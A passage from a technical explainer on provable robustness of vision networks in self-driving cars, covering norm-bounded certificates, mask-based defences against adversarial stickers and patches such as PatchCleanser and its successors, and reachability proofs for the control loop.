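| TinyImageNet | 1 | Wide | 41.9 | 28.4 | 4.0 |

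The networks trained to withstand changes of 8 grey levels misclassify more than 40 per cent of unaltered images, which would be unacceptable in a car. At 2 levels, the wide network has higher ordinary accuracy than the standard one but lower certified accuracy. The time limit may explain the lower certified accuracy. If every unfinished check had ended in a proof, certified accuracy would have been 74.6 per cent for the wide network and 72.6 per cent for the standard one.

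In the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Many of these problems did not involve images. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it. More programs competed in 2026 than in 2025, but the image networks were no larger. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) also lists VGG-16 as the largest network, and in both years the networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet had only 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters.

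A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to certify. Three road-sign classifiers in the competition have fewer than 2 million parameters each, and their weights are restricted to +1 and −1, which suits small processors. Two of them recognise German signs with more than 95 per cent accuracy. α,β-CROWN proved none of the 45 robustness properties set for the three classifiers and found counterexamples to 36.

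Results were better for a simplified version of the YOLO object detector. In 66 of 72 cases, α,β-CROWN proved that at least one box would still report the object with enough confidence, which is what a hiding attack tries to prevent. But the images were only 52 pixels square, and α,β-CROWN's developers, who proposed this test, had replaced the main part of the detector with a much smaller network.

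The reliability of a computer proof also depends on the program that produced it. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, another leading program, although this count includes missing counterexamples. The program ACT reported all 200 proofs for two small transformers, while α,β-CROWN produced 123. Most images with known counterexamples had been removed from that test, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed, and ACT had made 10 errors elsewhere. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which can introduce errors. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

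### A sticker measured as a small change

An ℓ2 radius of 1, the figure reported for ImageNet, is visually very small. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If every number changes by the same amount *c*, the ℓ2 size of the change is *c* × √150,528, or about 388*c*. A radius of 1 covers uniform changes only up to about 0.0026, which is about two-thirds of a grey level.

| Change to a 224 by 224 colour image | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size (grey levels) |
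|---|---|---|
| Rounding every number to a whole grey level | Up to 0.76 | Up to 0.5 |
| One black pixel turned white | 1.7 | 255 |
| Every number changed by 8 grey levels | 12.2 | 8 |
| Every number raised by 0.05 (slight brightening) | 19.4 | 13 |
| A patch on 2 per cent of the pixels, each number shifted by 0.5 | 27.4 | 128 |

Neither kind of certificate covers the patch in the last row, which occupies about 1,000 pixels, or a square 32 pixels wide. The patch changes about 3,011 color values by 0.5 each. Its ℓ2 size is therefore 0.5 × √3,011, or about 27 times the certified radius of 1. Its ℓ∞ size is 0.5, which is 16 times the largest change in the competition's certified-training results.

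Cullen and colleagues prove a general rule for converting between norms. If a certificate has radius *r* in the ℓ*p* norm and the image contains *d* numbers, it rules out attacks measured in the ℓ*q* norm only up to

min(*d*^(1/*q* − 1/*p*), 1) × *r*

Converting an ℓ2 certificate to ℓ∞ (*p* = 2, with 1/*q* = 0) gives a radius of *r*/√*d*, the 0.0026 calculated above. Converting from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 leaves the radius unchanged, so an ℓ∞ certificate for 8 grey levels covers every ℓ2 attack only up to size 0.031. It does cover a change of ℓ2 size 12.2 if the attacker spreads it evenly, but not a change of 0.04 to a single number. An attacker can therefore get around either certificate by distributing the change differently across the image.

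The proof does not establish what happens beyond the certified radius. Many patches of ℓ2 size 27 would not affect the model, but the certificate cannot distinguish them from those that would.

A larger radius would not solve the problem. With 10,000 noisy copies, randomised smoothing would need a σ of at least 8.6 to reach a radius of 27, and noise that strong would obscure an image whose values run from 0 to 1. Certifying such a radius would also be undesirable, because replacing a stop sign that fills a square 32 pixels wide with a speed limit sign can change the image by about this much. The certified model would then have to classify the new sign as a stop sign. Proofs designed for patches do not need such a large radius because they limit the area of the change instead of its magnitude.

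The changes that norm-bounded certificates do cover are mostly those of a digital attacker, who already has simpler ways to cause a crash.

### Rotation, scaling and lighting

Many ordinary physical changes are also large when measured pixel by pixel. If a sign shifts by one pixel, each pixel value along a black-and-white edge can change by as much as 1. Cullen and colleagues warn that norm-based certificates are unlikely to cover attacks that rotate or move an image.

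Researchers can instead describe such a change by its cause, such as the angle of a rotation, the factor by which an object grows, or a shift in brightness. If *T*(*x*, θ) is the image after a change with setting θ, the certificate guarantees that *F*(*T*(*x*, θ)) = *F*(*x*) for every θ in a stated range. The attacker then controls one or a few numbers instead of 150,528.

For example, suppose the attacker can change the brightness by adding the same amount to every number in the image. The software can then use one random brightness shift for each copy, and the smoothing formula gives a radius for brightness itself. With σ = 0.1 and the same votes as before, *R* is 0.05 × 2.56 = 0.128, or about 33 grey levels. The earlier certificate, which used separate noise on every number and had a radius of 0.64, covers a brightness shift of only 0.4 grey levels. The calculation assumes that no number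 reaches 0 or 1, where a camera would cut it off, so glare and deep shadow need separate treatment.

Rotation and scaling are harder because a turned or enlarged pixel rarely lines up with the original grid. The software must estimate values between pixels, so two rotations of 5 degrees don't produce exactly the same image as one of 10. A smoothing proof must allow for that difference. With interval bounds, the software finds the lowest and highest value each pixel takes over a range of angles, then carries these bounds through the network. The bounds include many images that no rotation could produce, so a wide range of angles must be split into many narrow ones, each with its own proof.

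The MetaRoom problems in the 2026 competition show how narrow those ranges can be. Each problem is to determine whether a classifier still recognises an indoor object after the camera moves slightly, typically by no more than a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees of rotation. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 cases and found counterexamples to 6. Because the problems use a separate range for each pixel, a counterexample may be an image that no camera movement could produce.

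A car travelling at 30 miles per hour moves 67 centimetres between frames at 20 frames a second. If each proof covers a range of plus or minus a hundredth of a millimetre, covering that distance would take more than 33,000 proofs for a single image.

Another approach uses a second network to generate the altered images. In one set of competition problems, this network slants handwritten digits, and the verifier checks every image the network can produce within a given range of settings. α,β-CROWN settled all 72 problems, proving 64 and finding counterexamples to 8. In another set, a network draws a camera view of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the system must estimate that distance correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of these 21 properties and disproved 12. These proofs cover wider and more natural changes than a few grey levels, but they apply only to images the generating network can draw,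 which excludes fog, for example, if the network never learned to draw it.

The competition also includes problems derived from a test of uneven brightness across an image. α,β-CROWN settled all 120 problems in the group, but the published scores combine the brightness problems with others about collision avoidance and small pixel changes, so there is no separate success rate for brightness.

A proof about rotation or lighting covers an attacker who tilts a sign or changes its illumination evenly. It also covers ordinary changes in viewpoint and daylight, which a car encounters far more often than an attack. It does not cover a sticker, because a sticker changes what is on the sign. To cover a stickered sign as a car approaches it, a proof would have to hold for every pattern the sticker could carry, at every size and angle at which the camera sees the sign.

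## Proofs against stickers and patches

A sticker that fills 5 by 5 pixels of a colour image sets 75 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so it could carry about 10¹⁸⁰ different patterns. No proof can check them one by one. But the sticker leaves every other pixel unchanged, and a 5 by 5 square fits into a 32 by 32 image in only 784 positions. If the software blacks out the right area, the pattern disappears, and the remaining pixels are the same as they would be without a sticker. A proof can then check a short list of partly hidden images instead of every pattern. Choosing the right area is difficult because the software isn't given the sticker's position, or told whether there is one.

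### From bounds to votes

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) credits Chiang and colleagues with the first certified defence against patches, published in 2020. The defence used interval bound propagation, letting each pixel inside the patch take any value from black to full brightness and fixing every other pixel at its exact value. Training a network to limit how much such wide ranges grow from layer to layer takes a great deal of computation, so the method works only for small networks and small images.

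Levine and Feizi (2020) instead had the classifier process small pieces of the image separately, such as vertical strips, with one vote per piece. In this method, called de-randomised smoothing, a patch can change only the votes of the pieces it touches.

Suppose a 32-pixel-wide image is divided into 32 overlapping strips, each 4 pixels wide, with the last few wrapping round to the left edge, and each strip gives one vote. A patch 5 pixels wide touches at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 strips. Each vote it changes takes one from the winner and can give one to a rival, so the patch can reduce the winner's lead by at most 16. If "stop" wins by 25 votes to 7, the patch can reduce this to 17 to 15 at worst, and the output is still "stop".

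PatchGuard (2021) sets a similar limit within a single run of the network. An image network computes features, which are numbers describing parts of the image, and each feature depends on an area called its receptive field. In modern networks this area is often the whole image, so a sticker in one corner can influence every feature. PatchGuard uses a network with small receptive fields. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PatchCURE*, give the largest number of features a patch can affect along one side of the image as

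⌈(*p* + *r* − 1)/*s*⌉

where *p* is the width of the patch, *r* is the width of a receptive field, *s* is the distance between neighbouring fields, and the brackets mean rounding up. With a 32-pixel patch and 17-pixel fields set 8 pixels apart, the result is 6. A 224-pixel image has 26 such fields along each side, so the patch affects at most 36 of 676 features. The software then combines the features in a way that limits the influence of any 36, for example by capping their values.

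The price of both methods is accuracy, because a network that sees only small pieces is worse at recognising objects.

### Why two rounds of masks are enough

PatchCleanser hides parts of the image before the network receives it, so it works with any classifier. The attacker may place one square patch anywhere, with any content, and may know everything about the defence. The defender must state the largest patch size in advance.

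The defender first prepares a set of square masks such that at least one covers the patch completely, wherever it is. If neighbouring masks start *s* pixels apart and the patch is *p* pixels wide, each mask must be at least *m* = *p* + *s* − 1 pixels wide. The first mask covers pixels 0 to *m* − 1, so a patch that extends past its right edge must start at pixel *m* − *p* + 1 = *s* or later. The second mask starts at pixel *s*, so no patch position is missed between the two. The same rule applies vertically.

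The software then works in three steps:

1. It applies each mask separately and classifies each masked image. If all the labels agree, it outputs that label.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose label differs from the most common one, keeps that mask in place, and adds every mask in the set in turn. If all these two-mask images get the same label as the first mask alone, it outputs that label.
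3. If no mask passes this test, it outputs the most common label from the first step.

One round would not be enough. With 36 masks, an attacker might find a pattern that gives "Speed Limit 45" under 34 of them, "yield" under another, and "stop" only under the mask that hides the sticker. "Yield" and "stop" would then have one vote each, with no way to determine which is correct. The second round rules out "yield", because adding the mask that hides the sticker changes the label to "stop".

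To check the guarantee for an unaltered image *x* with a known label *y*, an evaluator tests whether the classifier *f* outputs *y* under every pair of masks, including pairs that use the same mask twice and so amount to a single mask. If it does, the software outputs *y* for every patched version *x*′ of that image.

To prove this, let *m*\* be a mask that covers the patch. With *m*\* in place, the patched and unaltered images are identical. For any second mask *m*, therefore,

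*f*(*x*′ · *m*\* · *m*) = *f*(*x* · *m*\* · *m*) = *y*

The software can reach its output in only three ways, and each of them gives *y*:

- **All first-round labels agree.** One of these labels comes from *m*\* and is *y*, so the agreed label is *y*.
- **A differing mask passes the second round.** One of its two-mask images includes *m*\* and gets the label *y*. All the labels in that round agree, so the output is *y*.
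- **No differing mask passes.** If the most common label were wrong, *m*\* would be one of the differing masks. It would then pass the second round, because every pair that includes it gives *y*, and the software would not have reached this step. The most common label must therefore be *y*.

The evaluator doesn't have to run any attacks, and no attacker within the threat model can reduce accuracy on the test images below the certified accuracy.

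The table shows progress in this line of work, using figures that Xiang and colleagues collected. The patch covers 2.4 per cent of each CIFAR-10 image and 2 per cent of each ImageNet image.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10, certified accuracy (%) | ImageNet, ordinary accuracy (%) | ImageNet, certified accuracy (%) | Time per ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation | 47.8 | 30.8 | Not feasible | Not feasible | – |
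| De-randomised smoothing | 83.9 | 56.2 | 44.4 | 14.0 | 4.7 s |
| PatchGuard | 83.9 | 47.3 | 54.6 | 26.0 | 0.04 s |
| PatchCleanser | 98.7 | 89.1 | 83.9 | 62.1 | 0.67 s |

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is higher than the ordinary accuracy of the earlier methods. Part of the gain comes from the classifier, a vision transformer that is 84.8 per cent accurate without any defence. With a ResNet, an older type of network, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is 53.0 per cent, still twice PatchGuard's.

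### A worked example with traffic signs

*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies PatchCleanser to 43 classes of German road signs. The smaller network in the paper has 0.73 million parameters and takes images of 32 by 32 pixels. The attacker can place one patch of 5 by 5 pixels, which covers 2.4 per cent of the image.

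If masks start 5 pixels apart, each must be 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 pixels wide. Along each side of the image, they start at pixels 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 23, and the last mask ends at the edge. This gives 6 × 6 = 36 masks. Testing each mask alone and every pair of different masks takes 36 + 630 = 666 checks per sign.

After ordinary training, the network classified 97.9 per cent of unaltered signs correctly but passed all 666 checks on only 1.7 per cent. A single mask near the border left the error rate at about 3 per cent, while each of the four central masks raised it to between 50 and 59 per cent. The symbol that distinguishes one sign from another is usually in the centre. Without its digits, a 30 sign looks like an 80 sign. None of the 651 speed limit signs in the test passed all the checks.

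Saxena and colleagues then trained the network on images with a random pair of the defence's own masks applied to each. Half the time, they drew one of the two masks from the 16 positions nearest the centre. The proof still holds because it doesn't depend on how the network was trained. They trained ResNet-50, a network of 23.6 million parameters, in the same way, using 128-pixel images, 20-pixel patches and 38-pixel masks.

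| Network | Training | Unaltered signs, no defence (%) | Unaltered signs, with defence (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Attacked signs, with defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Ordinary | 97.9 | 93.8 | 1.7 | 72.8 |
| Small network | With masks | 97.3 | 93.2 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 99.2 | 96.1 | 4.8 | 74.6 |
| ResNet-50 | With masks | 97.9 | 93.7 | 60.0 | 85.7 |

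The last column gives the result of one attack, which optimised each patch against the undefended network. A better attack could lower the retrained ResNet-50's accuracy on these images from 85.7 per cent, but not below 60.0 per cent. Without the new training, PatchCleanser slightly lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on attacked signs, from 76.6 to 74.6 per cent.

Protection also reduces accuracy when nobody is attacking. The undefended ResNet-50 misclassified 0.8 per cent of unaltered signs, while the retrained and defended version misclassified 6.3 per cent.

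The rise from 4.8 to 60.0 per cent probably overstates the benefit of training with the defence's own masks. The networks in the comparison had not been trained on masked images, whereas the original PatchCleanser trained its classifiers on images with two randomly placed squares blacked out. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) started from that stronger baseline and replaced the random squares with the masks that most harmed the classifier, choosing the worst single mask and then the worst one to add to it. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 58.1 to 62.3 per cent against a patch covering 3 per cent of the image. Random squares might have achieved much of the improvement on traffic signs, but Saxena and colleagues did not test them.

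Their paper is a preprint, and it uses 2,000 of the 12,630 available test images. That sample size gives the 60.0 per cent figure a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. This does not include variation between training runs, because the team trained each network only once with each method. All the patches were digital.

Better training cannot make every sign certifiable because, as Saha and colleagues note, certification is impossible when the masks hide the object completely. In an image 32 pixels wide, two overlapping masks can black out an area 14 pixels wide and 9 high, which may be enough to hide the number on a speed limit sign.

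### Computing time and newer methods

Suppose one pass through the network takes 2 milliseconds. The first round of 36 passes takes 72 milliseconds, in which a car at 30 miles per hour travels about a metre. All 666 passes would take 1.3 seconds, in which the car would travel 18 metres, more than it needs to stop.

An unaltered sign usually needs only the first round, but a successful sticker triggers the second. If four masks give a different answer from the rest, for example, the software needs 170 passes, which take about a third of a second. An attacker can therefore slow the software down even when the proof guarantees the right answer. The software can run the passes in parallel on several processors, and Xiang and colleagues also suggest applying the defence to only some frames of a video.

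PatchCURE reduces computation by splitting the network in two. The front part has small receptive fields and runs once. PatchCURE then applies the two rounds of masks to the features instead of the image, so only the back part runs repeatedly. Moving the split trades speed against accuracy. At the slow extreme, where there is no front part, PatchCURE is the same as PatchCleanser. Xiang and colleagues report that their fastest versions run at about the speed of an undefended network, with certified accuracy more than 18 percentage points above earlier fast defences.

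Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, use only one round of masking. They place the masks so that at least *k* of them cover each possible patch, with *k* set to 6 in their main tests. If all the labels agree, the software outputs that label. Otherwise, it outputs a label that appears exactly *k* times, or the most common label if no label does. On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2 per cent of the image, they report certified accuracy of 75.5 per cent, 13.4 points above PatchCleanser.

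The proof shows that the masks cover the patch often enough, but not that this vote gives the right label. The formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks for the 2 per cent setting. Suppose six of these masks cover a sticker on a stop sign and produce the label "stop". Suppose also that the attacker's pattern produces "speed limit" under 1,169 of the others and "stop" under the last one. "Stop" then appears seven times and no label appears exactly six times, so the software outputs "speed limit". Unless a further argument rules this out, the 75.5 per cent is not a proven minimum.

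CertMask may not be faster than PatchCleanser in this setting. Lyu and colleagues point out that CertMask's computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of that number. But CertMask uses far more masks here, and its 1,176 passes would take about 2.4 seconds at 2 milliseconds each.

In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested PatchCURE alongside their own method for images that may already contain a patch. The table compares results on ImageNet for a patch covering about 2 per cent of the image.

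| Defence | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 83.9 | 62.1 | 36 to 666 full passes |
| PatchCURE | 81.4 | 53.4 | One pass through the front part, many through the back |
| MRCert | 81.3 | 39.5 | As PatchCURE, but with up to four masks at once |
| CertMask | 84.5 | 75.5 (proof incomplete) | 1,176 full passes |

A street scene usually contains several kinds of object, so one label is not enough. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) treats each kind as a separate yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a bicycle, and applies PatchCleanser to each. One pass through the network produces the outputs for every class, so extra classes add little computation.

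They also use the fact that a single patch can be in only one place. Suppose a dog, a bicycle and some people all fail certification, but the dog and bicycle are vulnerable only to a patch at the bottom left and the people only to one near the top. No single patch can hide them all, so the proof can guarantee that the software reports at least one.

On MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the undefended classifier had an average precision of 91.1. With the defence, average precision was 85.3 on unaltered images, with a certified minimum of 44.9 against a patch covering 2 per cent of the image. Many objects in these scenes are small, so a mask can hide them completely. Using 16 masks instead of 36 reduced the number of checks from 666 to 136 and lowered the scores by no more than 2 points. A car with limited computing power could therefore skip most of the checks with little loss of protection,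 at least on images like these.

### Certifying an image that may already have a patch

PatchCleanser's certificate applies to an unaltered image whose correct label the evaluator knows. In a moving car, the camera image may already include a sticker, and the sign's correct label isn't available.

Zhou and colleagues prove that running the same checks on the camera image cannot confirm the label if an attack succeeds on an image that PatchCleanser certifies. The checks pass only if every pair of masks gives the same label as the unmasked image. The mask that covers the sticker restores the correct label, but the unmasked image gets a wrong one, so the checks must fail. PatchCleanser still outputs the correct label, but the checks cannot establish that the label is trustworthy.

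MRCert avoids this problem by using more masks. It looks for one mask whose label stays the same whichever three masks the software adds to it. If the first mask covers the sticker, the other three show that a second patch would not change the label either. A single patch could turn the camera image back into the unaltered image, so a label that no single patch can change must also be the label for the unaltered scene.

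The classifier must be correct under every combination of four masks to guarantee such a certificate for every patched version of an image. With 36 masks, there are 66,711 combinations of one to four. MRCert is practical because it builds on PatchCURE, which reruns only the later layers of the network. Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds each.

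Far fewer images meet this condition. The share was 38.7 per cent for a patch 16 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image and 15.6 per cent for one 32 pixels wide. Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 ImageNet images with 32-pixel patches. MRCert gave the correct label for 49.0 per cent of them, and about half of those labels came with a certificate. PatchCURE gave the correct label for 62.2 per cent but could not certify any of them.

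The certificate assumes that the image contains at most one patch, no larger than the stated size. It guarantees only that the label matches what the software would output without the patch, so if the classifier misreads the clean sign, MRCert can certify the wrong label.

### Detecting an attack without recovering the answer

A certified detection method gives a weaker guarantee that any patch that changes the label will trigger an alarm. The software labels the image unmasked and under each single mask, and raises the alarm if any of the labels differ.

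Suppose the classifier labels the unaltered image correctly under each mask on its own. If a patch is added, some mask covers it, so the classifier still gives the correct label under that mask. If it mislabels the patched image without a mask, the two labels differ and the alarm sounds. With 36 masks and no second round, this takes 37 passes, or 74 milliseconds at 2 milliseconds each.

More images can meet this condition because it involves single masks rather than pairs. Xiang and colleagues compared PatchCleanser with a detection method called Minority Reports, using the same masks and a 2 per cent patch on ImageNet. Minority Reports' certified rate reached 74.3 per cent, compared with about 62 per cent for PatchCleanser, but only at settings that lowered its ordinary accuracy. When both methods had an ordinary accuracy of about 84 per cent, their certified rates were both around 60 per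 cent.

CertMask's 75.5 per cent is close to the best detection rate. This may be because its single round of masks is enough to detect a patch but not always to recover the right label.

If a car stops whenever its attack detector raises an alarm, an attacker can block traffic by setting off the alarm, whether or not the detector has a proof. Xiang and colleagues note that a fully driverless car has no human to take over. Recovery doesn't have this weakness, because the software always outputs a label.

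Detection methods can also raise false alarms. With one central mask applied, the ordinarily trained traffic-sign network failed to recognise more than half of the unaltered signs. A detection method using that network would raise a false alarm on most unaltered signs.

### Object detectors

*DetectorGuard* (2021) describes the first general method with a proof against patches that hide objects from a detector. The method adapts a certified image classifier to find areas that seem to contain an object, then checks whether the detector's boxes cover them.

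Its guarantee covers only about 30 per cent of objects in one standard collection of photographs and 10 per cent in MS-COCO, according to *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022). These figures are for a patch that covers 1 per cent of the image and lies far from the object. A sticker on the object itself is harder to defend against.

ObjectSeeker draws evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the image. Each line divides the image into two parts, and the software runs an ordinary detector on each part with the other blacked out. If a line misses the patch, one of its parts contains no attacked pixels, and the detector will probably find the object there if enough of it is visible. With ten lines in each direction, the detector runs on 40 masked images as well as the original. The software then removes duplicate boxes and reports the rest.

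Unlike PatchCleanser, ObjectSeeker can run without being given the patch's size or shape. An evaluator still needs both to calculate certified recall, the share of real objects that the software is provably guaranteed to detect. Across three image collections, including KITTI's driving photographs, ObjectSeeker's certified recall was two to six times that of DetectorGuard, and performance on unaltered images fell by only about 1 per cent.

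This guarantee covers hiding attacks but not appearing attacks. The software keeps boxes that the detector finds in any half-image, so a patch meant to create a phantom object has more chances to succeed. A car that uses this method to avoid missing pedestrians may become more likely to brake for people who are not there.

The proof also guarantees little about an object's size or distance. The certified box has the right label and covers more than a set share of the real object, but it may be much larger than the object. A planner that estimates distance from box size could therefore place a distant pedestrian too close, even when the detection is certified.

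### Where the proof stops

The guarantee requires a single mask to cover the whole patch, so it can fail if the patch is even slightly larger than assumed. In the traffic-sign example, a patch 6 pixels wide that starts at pixel 4 ends at pixel 9. The first mask ends at pixel 8 and the second begins at pixel 5, so neither covers the whole patch. The defence may still give the right answer, but the proof no longer applies. Lens blur makes this more likely with a real sticker by spreading the sticker's colours into neighbouring pixels. The defender should therefore assume a patch somewhat larger than the sticker.

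PatchCleanser's certified accuracy falls as the patch grows, because a larger patch needs a larger mask, which hides more of the object. On ImageNet, it was 62.1 per cent for a 32-pixel patch, 46.1 per cent for a 64-pixel patch and 20.5 per cent for a 112-pixel patch, which fills a quarter of the image.

The share of images that can be certified also depends on the shape and number of stickers. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, Xiang and colleagues certified 68.2 per cent against a square patch covering 1 per cent of the image, but only 49.8 per cent against any rectangle of the same area. They certified 45.8 per cent against two 1 per cent squares, compared with 63.2 per cent against one 2 per cent square. For two patches, the software must use pairs of masks instead of single masks, and the evaluator must check combinations of four masks.

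A proof about one small patch does not cover even the standard example of a physical attack, the stop sign on which Eykholt and colleagues put several stickers in 2017. If a stop sign 76 centimetres wide fills an image 32 pixels wide, a patch 5 pixels wide corresponds to a single sticker about 12 centimetres across.

Distance affects classifiers and detectors differently. If the software crops the image to the sign and resizes it for a classifier, the sticker fills about the same share of the picture at any distance. A detector receives the whole camera frame, where the sticker grows as the car approaches. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 30-centimetre sticker is 20 pixels wide at 15 metres and 60 pixels wide at 5 metres. A proof for patches up to 32 pixels wide would cover this sticker until the car was about 9 metres away, when a car travelling at 30 miles per hour should already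 be braking. A poster one metre wide on the back of a lorry would exceed the limit once the car was within 31 metres.

No certificate of this kind can guarantee the correct label when a poster covers the whole sign, as in the attack by Eykholt and colleagues. A mask large enough to remove the poster also removes the sign, leaving no clean pixels from which to recover the label.

The proof makes no assumption about how the attacker changes the pixels, so it covers a small spot of projected light that stays within the stated square. It does not cover a projector that lights the whole sign or a beam aimed at the camera that spreads glare across the frame.

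## Proofs about the whole control loop

A certificate for one image guarantees the model's answer to that image, but not what the car will do. Driving is a closed loop, so one successful attack can put the car in a position that no test image represents.

Certifying every image during an approach is rarely possible. Saxena and colleagues reached a certification rate of 60 per cent on traffic signs. If each image independently had that chance of being certifiable, all 20 images in a sequence would be certifiable on about one approach in 27,000.

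Guaranteeing behaviour requires a different kind of proof: that the machine stays in safe states whatever the attacker does within the threat model.

### Reachable sets and safe sets

A machine's state is the list of numbers that determines its movement, such as its speed and its distance from a stop line. The safe set, *S*, contains every state that the engineers consider acceptable. The reachable set, *Xₜ*, contains every state the machine could be in after *t* steps, given any permitted starting state and any permitted action by the attacker. Each reachable set follows from the one before:

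*Xₜ₊₁* = { next(*s*, *u*(*h*(*s*, *a*))) for every *s* in *Xₜ* and every *a* in *A* }

Here *A* is the set of changes the threat model allows, *h*(*s*, *a*) is the camera image in state *s* under change *a*, *u* is the controller's response to that image, and "next" is the law of motion. The machine is safe if *Xₜ* lies entirely inside *S* at every step.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) use this structure with lighting and weather in place of an attacker. They also require the machine to reach a goal, which rules out a controller that stays safe by never moving.

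Software can rarely compute these sets exactly, so, as with interval bounds, it computes larger sets that are guaranteed to contain them. If one of these larger sets extends beyond *S*, the result is inconclusive.

### A stop sign at 15 metres a second

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. A car travels at 15 metres a second (34 miles per hour) towards a stop sign that its camera can make out from 50 metres. The camera takes ten images a second. The calculation assumes that:

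- the car keeps its speed until it detects the sign, then brakes at 6 metres per second squared without delay
- the first usable image comes exactly 50 metres before the stop line, where the sign stands
- the software stores the sign and its position after one detection and keeps them until the car has stopped
- the attacker can change only the appearance of the sign, within the limits of the threat model
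- no map lists the sign, and no other road user affects the car.

Braking takes *v*²/2*a* = 225/12 = 18.75 metres, which leaves 31.25 metres. The car moves 1.5 metres between images, so it can miss 20 images and still stop if it detects the sign in the 21st, taken at 20 metres. With a half-second delay before braking, it could miss only 15. If it braked immediately but at 3.4 metres per second squared, it could miss 11.

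One guaranteed detection among those 21 images therefore defeats a hiding attack, so it is enough to prove that no permitted pattern can hide the sign in one particular image. In principle, a weaker proof would be enough, because a printed pattern cannot change as the car approaches. The car is safe if every permitted pattern fails to hide the sign in at least one image, even if that image differs from pattern to pattern. Single-image certificates cannot exploit this, because they allow for a different pattern in each image.

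All 21 images show the same sign, so their certification results are not independent. If the proof fails because a mask can cover the digits on a speed limit sign, for example, it probably fails at every distance. With a certification rate of 60 per cent, 40 per cent of signs would have no certifiable image in the worst case, compared with about one in 230 million if the images were independent.

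An appearing attack is much harder to rule out, because the proof must exclude a false detection in every image. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so even if 99.9 per cent of them could be certified, 36 an hour could not. The attacker would still need a fake sign in view when one of those 36 was taken.

The designers could require three consecutive detections before the car stores a sign. The proof would then need to cover only one of every three consecutive images to rule out a fake sign, but it would have to guarantee three detections in a row to rule out an attack that hides a real one.

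### Smoothing inside a controller

*Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) combines an image certificate with a controller that has its own stability proof. A network classifies the weather or road surface in a camera frame. Each label corresponds to a range of cornering stiffness, the sideways force the tyres produce per radian of slip when the slip angle is small. The range is 80,000 to 120,000 newtons per radian in sunshine and 20,000 to 40,000 in snow. The controller uses this range to set its steering and the highest speed at which it can keep the car stable in its lane.

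Some errors in this system are harmless. A car that mistakes sunshine for snow slows down, but the opposite mistake may make it skid. Yang and colleagues therefore list the safe alternatives to each label. In light rain, for example, "heavy rain" and "snow" are safe but "sunny" is not.

The method uses the randomised smoothing formula but compares the winning label with the most common unsafe label instead of the runner-up. Suppose σ is 0.5, the noisy copies are labelled "light rain" 70 per cent of the time, "heavy rain" 25 per cent and "sunny" 5 per cent, and only "sunny" is unsafe. The ordinary ℓ2 radius is then 0.30, while the radius within which the answer stays safe is 0.54.

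The published proof has a gap where its two parts meet. The controller's theorem requires the range given to the controller to contain the true stiffness. If an attack changes "sunny" to "snow", the label is safe by the paper's definition, but the controller receives a range of 20,000 to 40,000 when the true value is at least 80,000. The lower speed may well keep the car stable, but the theorem does not prove that. One remedy would be to give the controller a range that covers every condition for which "snow" is a safe label, here 20,000 to 120,000.

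A second version avoids this problem. The network estimates the stiffness directly, and the software takes the median of its estimates over noisy copies of the input. An attack of ℓ2 size ε can move the median no further than the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) percentiles of the original estimates, which are the 16th and 84th when ε equals σ. The controller receives this interval, widened to allow for the network's ordinary error. The theorem holds for attacks of any size, but a larger ε widens the interval and slows the car, and eventually zero may be the only speed that satisfies the conditions.

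The team tested both versions on frames from the CARLA simulator and on two sets of real road images. On the CARLA frames, a standard attack reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy from 98.6 per cent to zero and raised a measure of the car's instability from 0 to 200. Smoothing cut the instability under attack to 6.4. With direct estimates of stiffness, the attack raised the undefended system's instability to 200 on all three sets of images, and smoothing brought it back to 0 with almost no loss of speed. The paper gives the attack's size as 255 without a unit, so it is unclear whether the attack was within the certified limits.

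The result concerns stability in a lane. A car can follow its lane perfectly and still drive past a stop sign.

### Certificates for learned policies

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called a policy. Many policies use a network that estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*, and choose the action with the highest estimate. An attacker who shifts the observed position of a pedestrian can make the network give a dangerous action the highest estimate.

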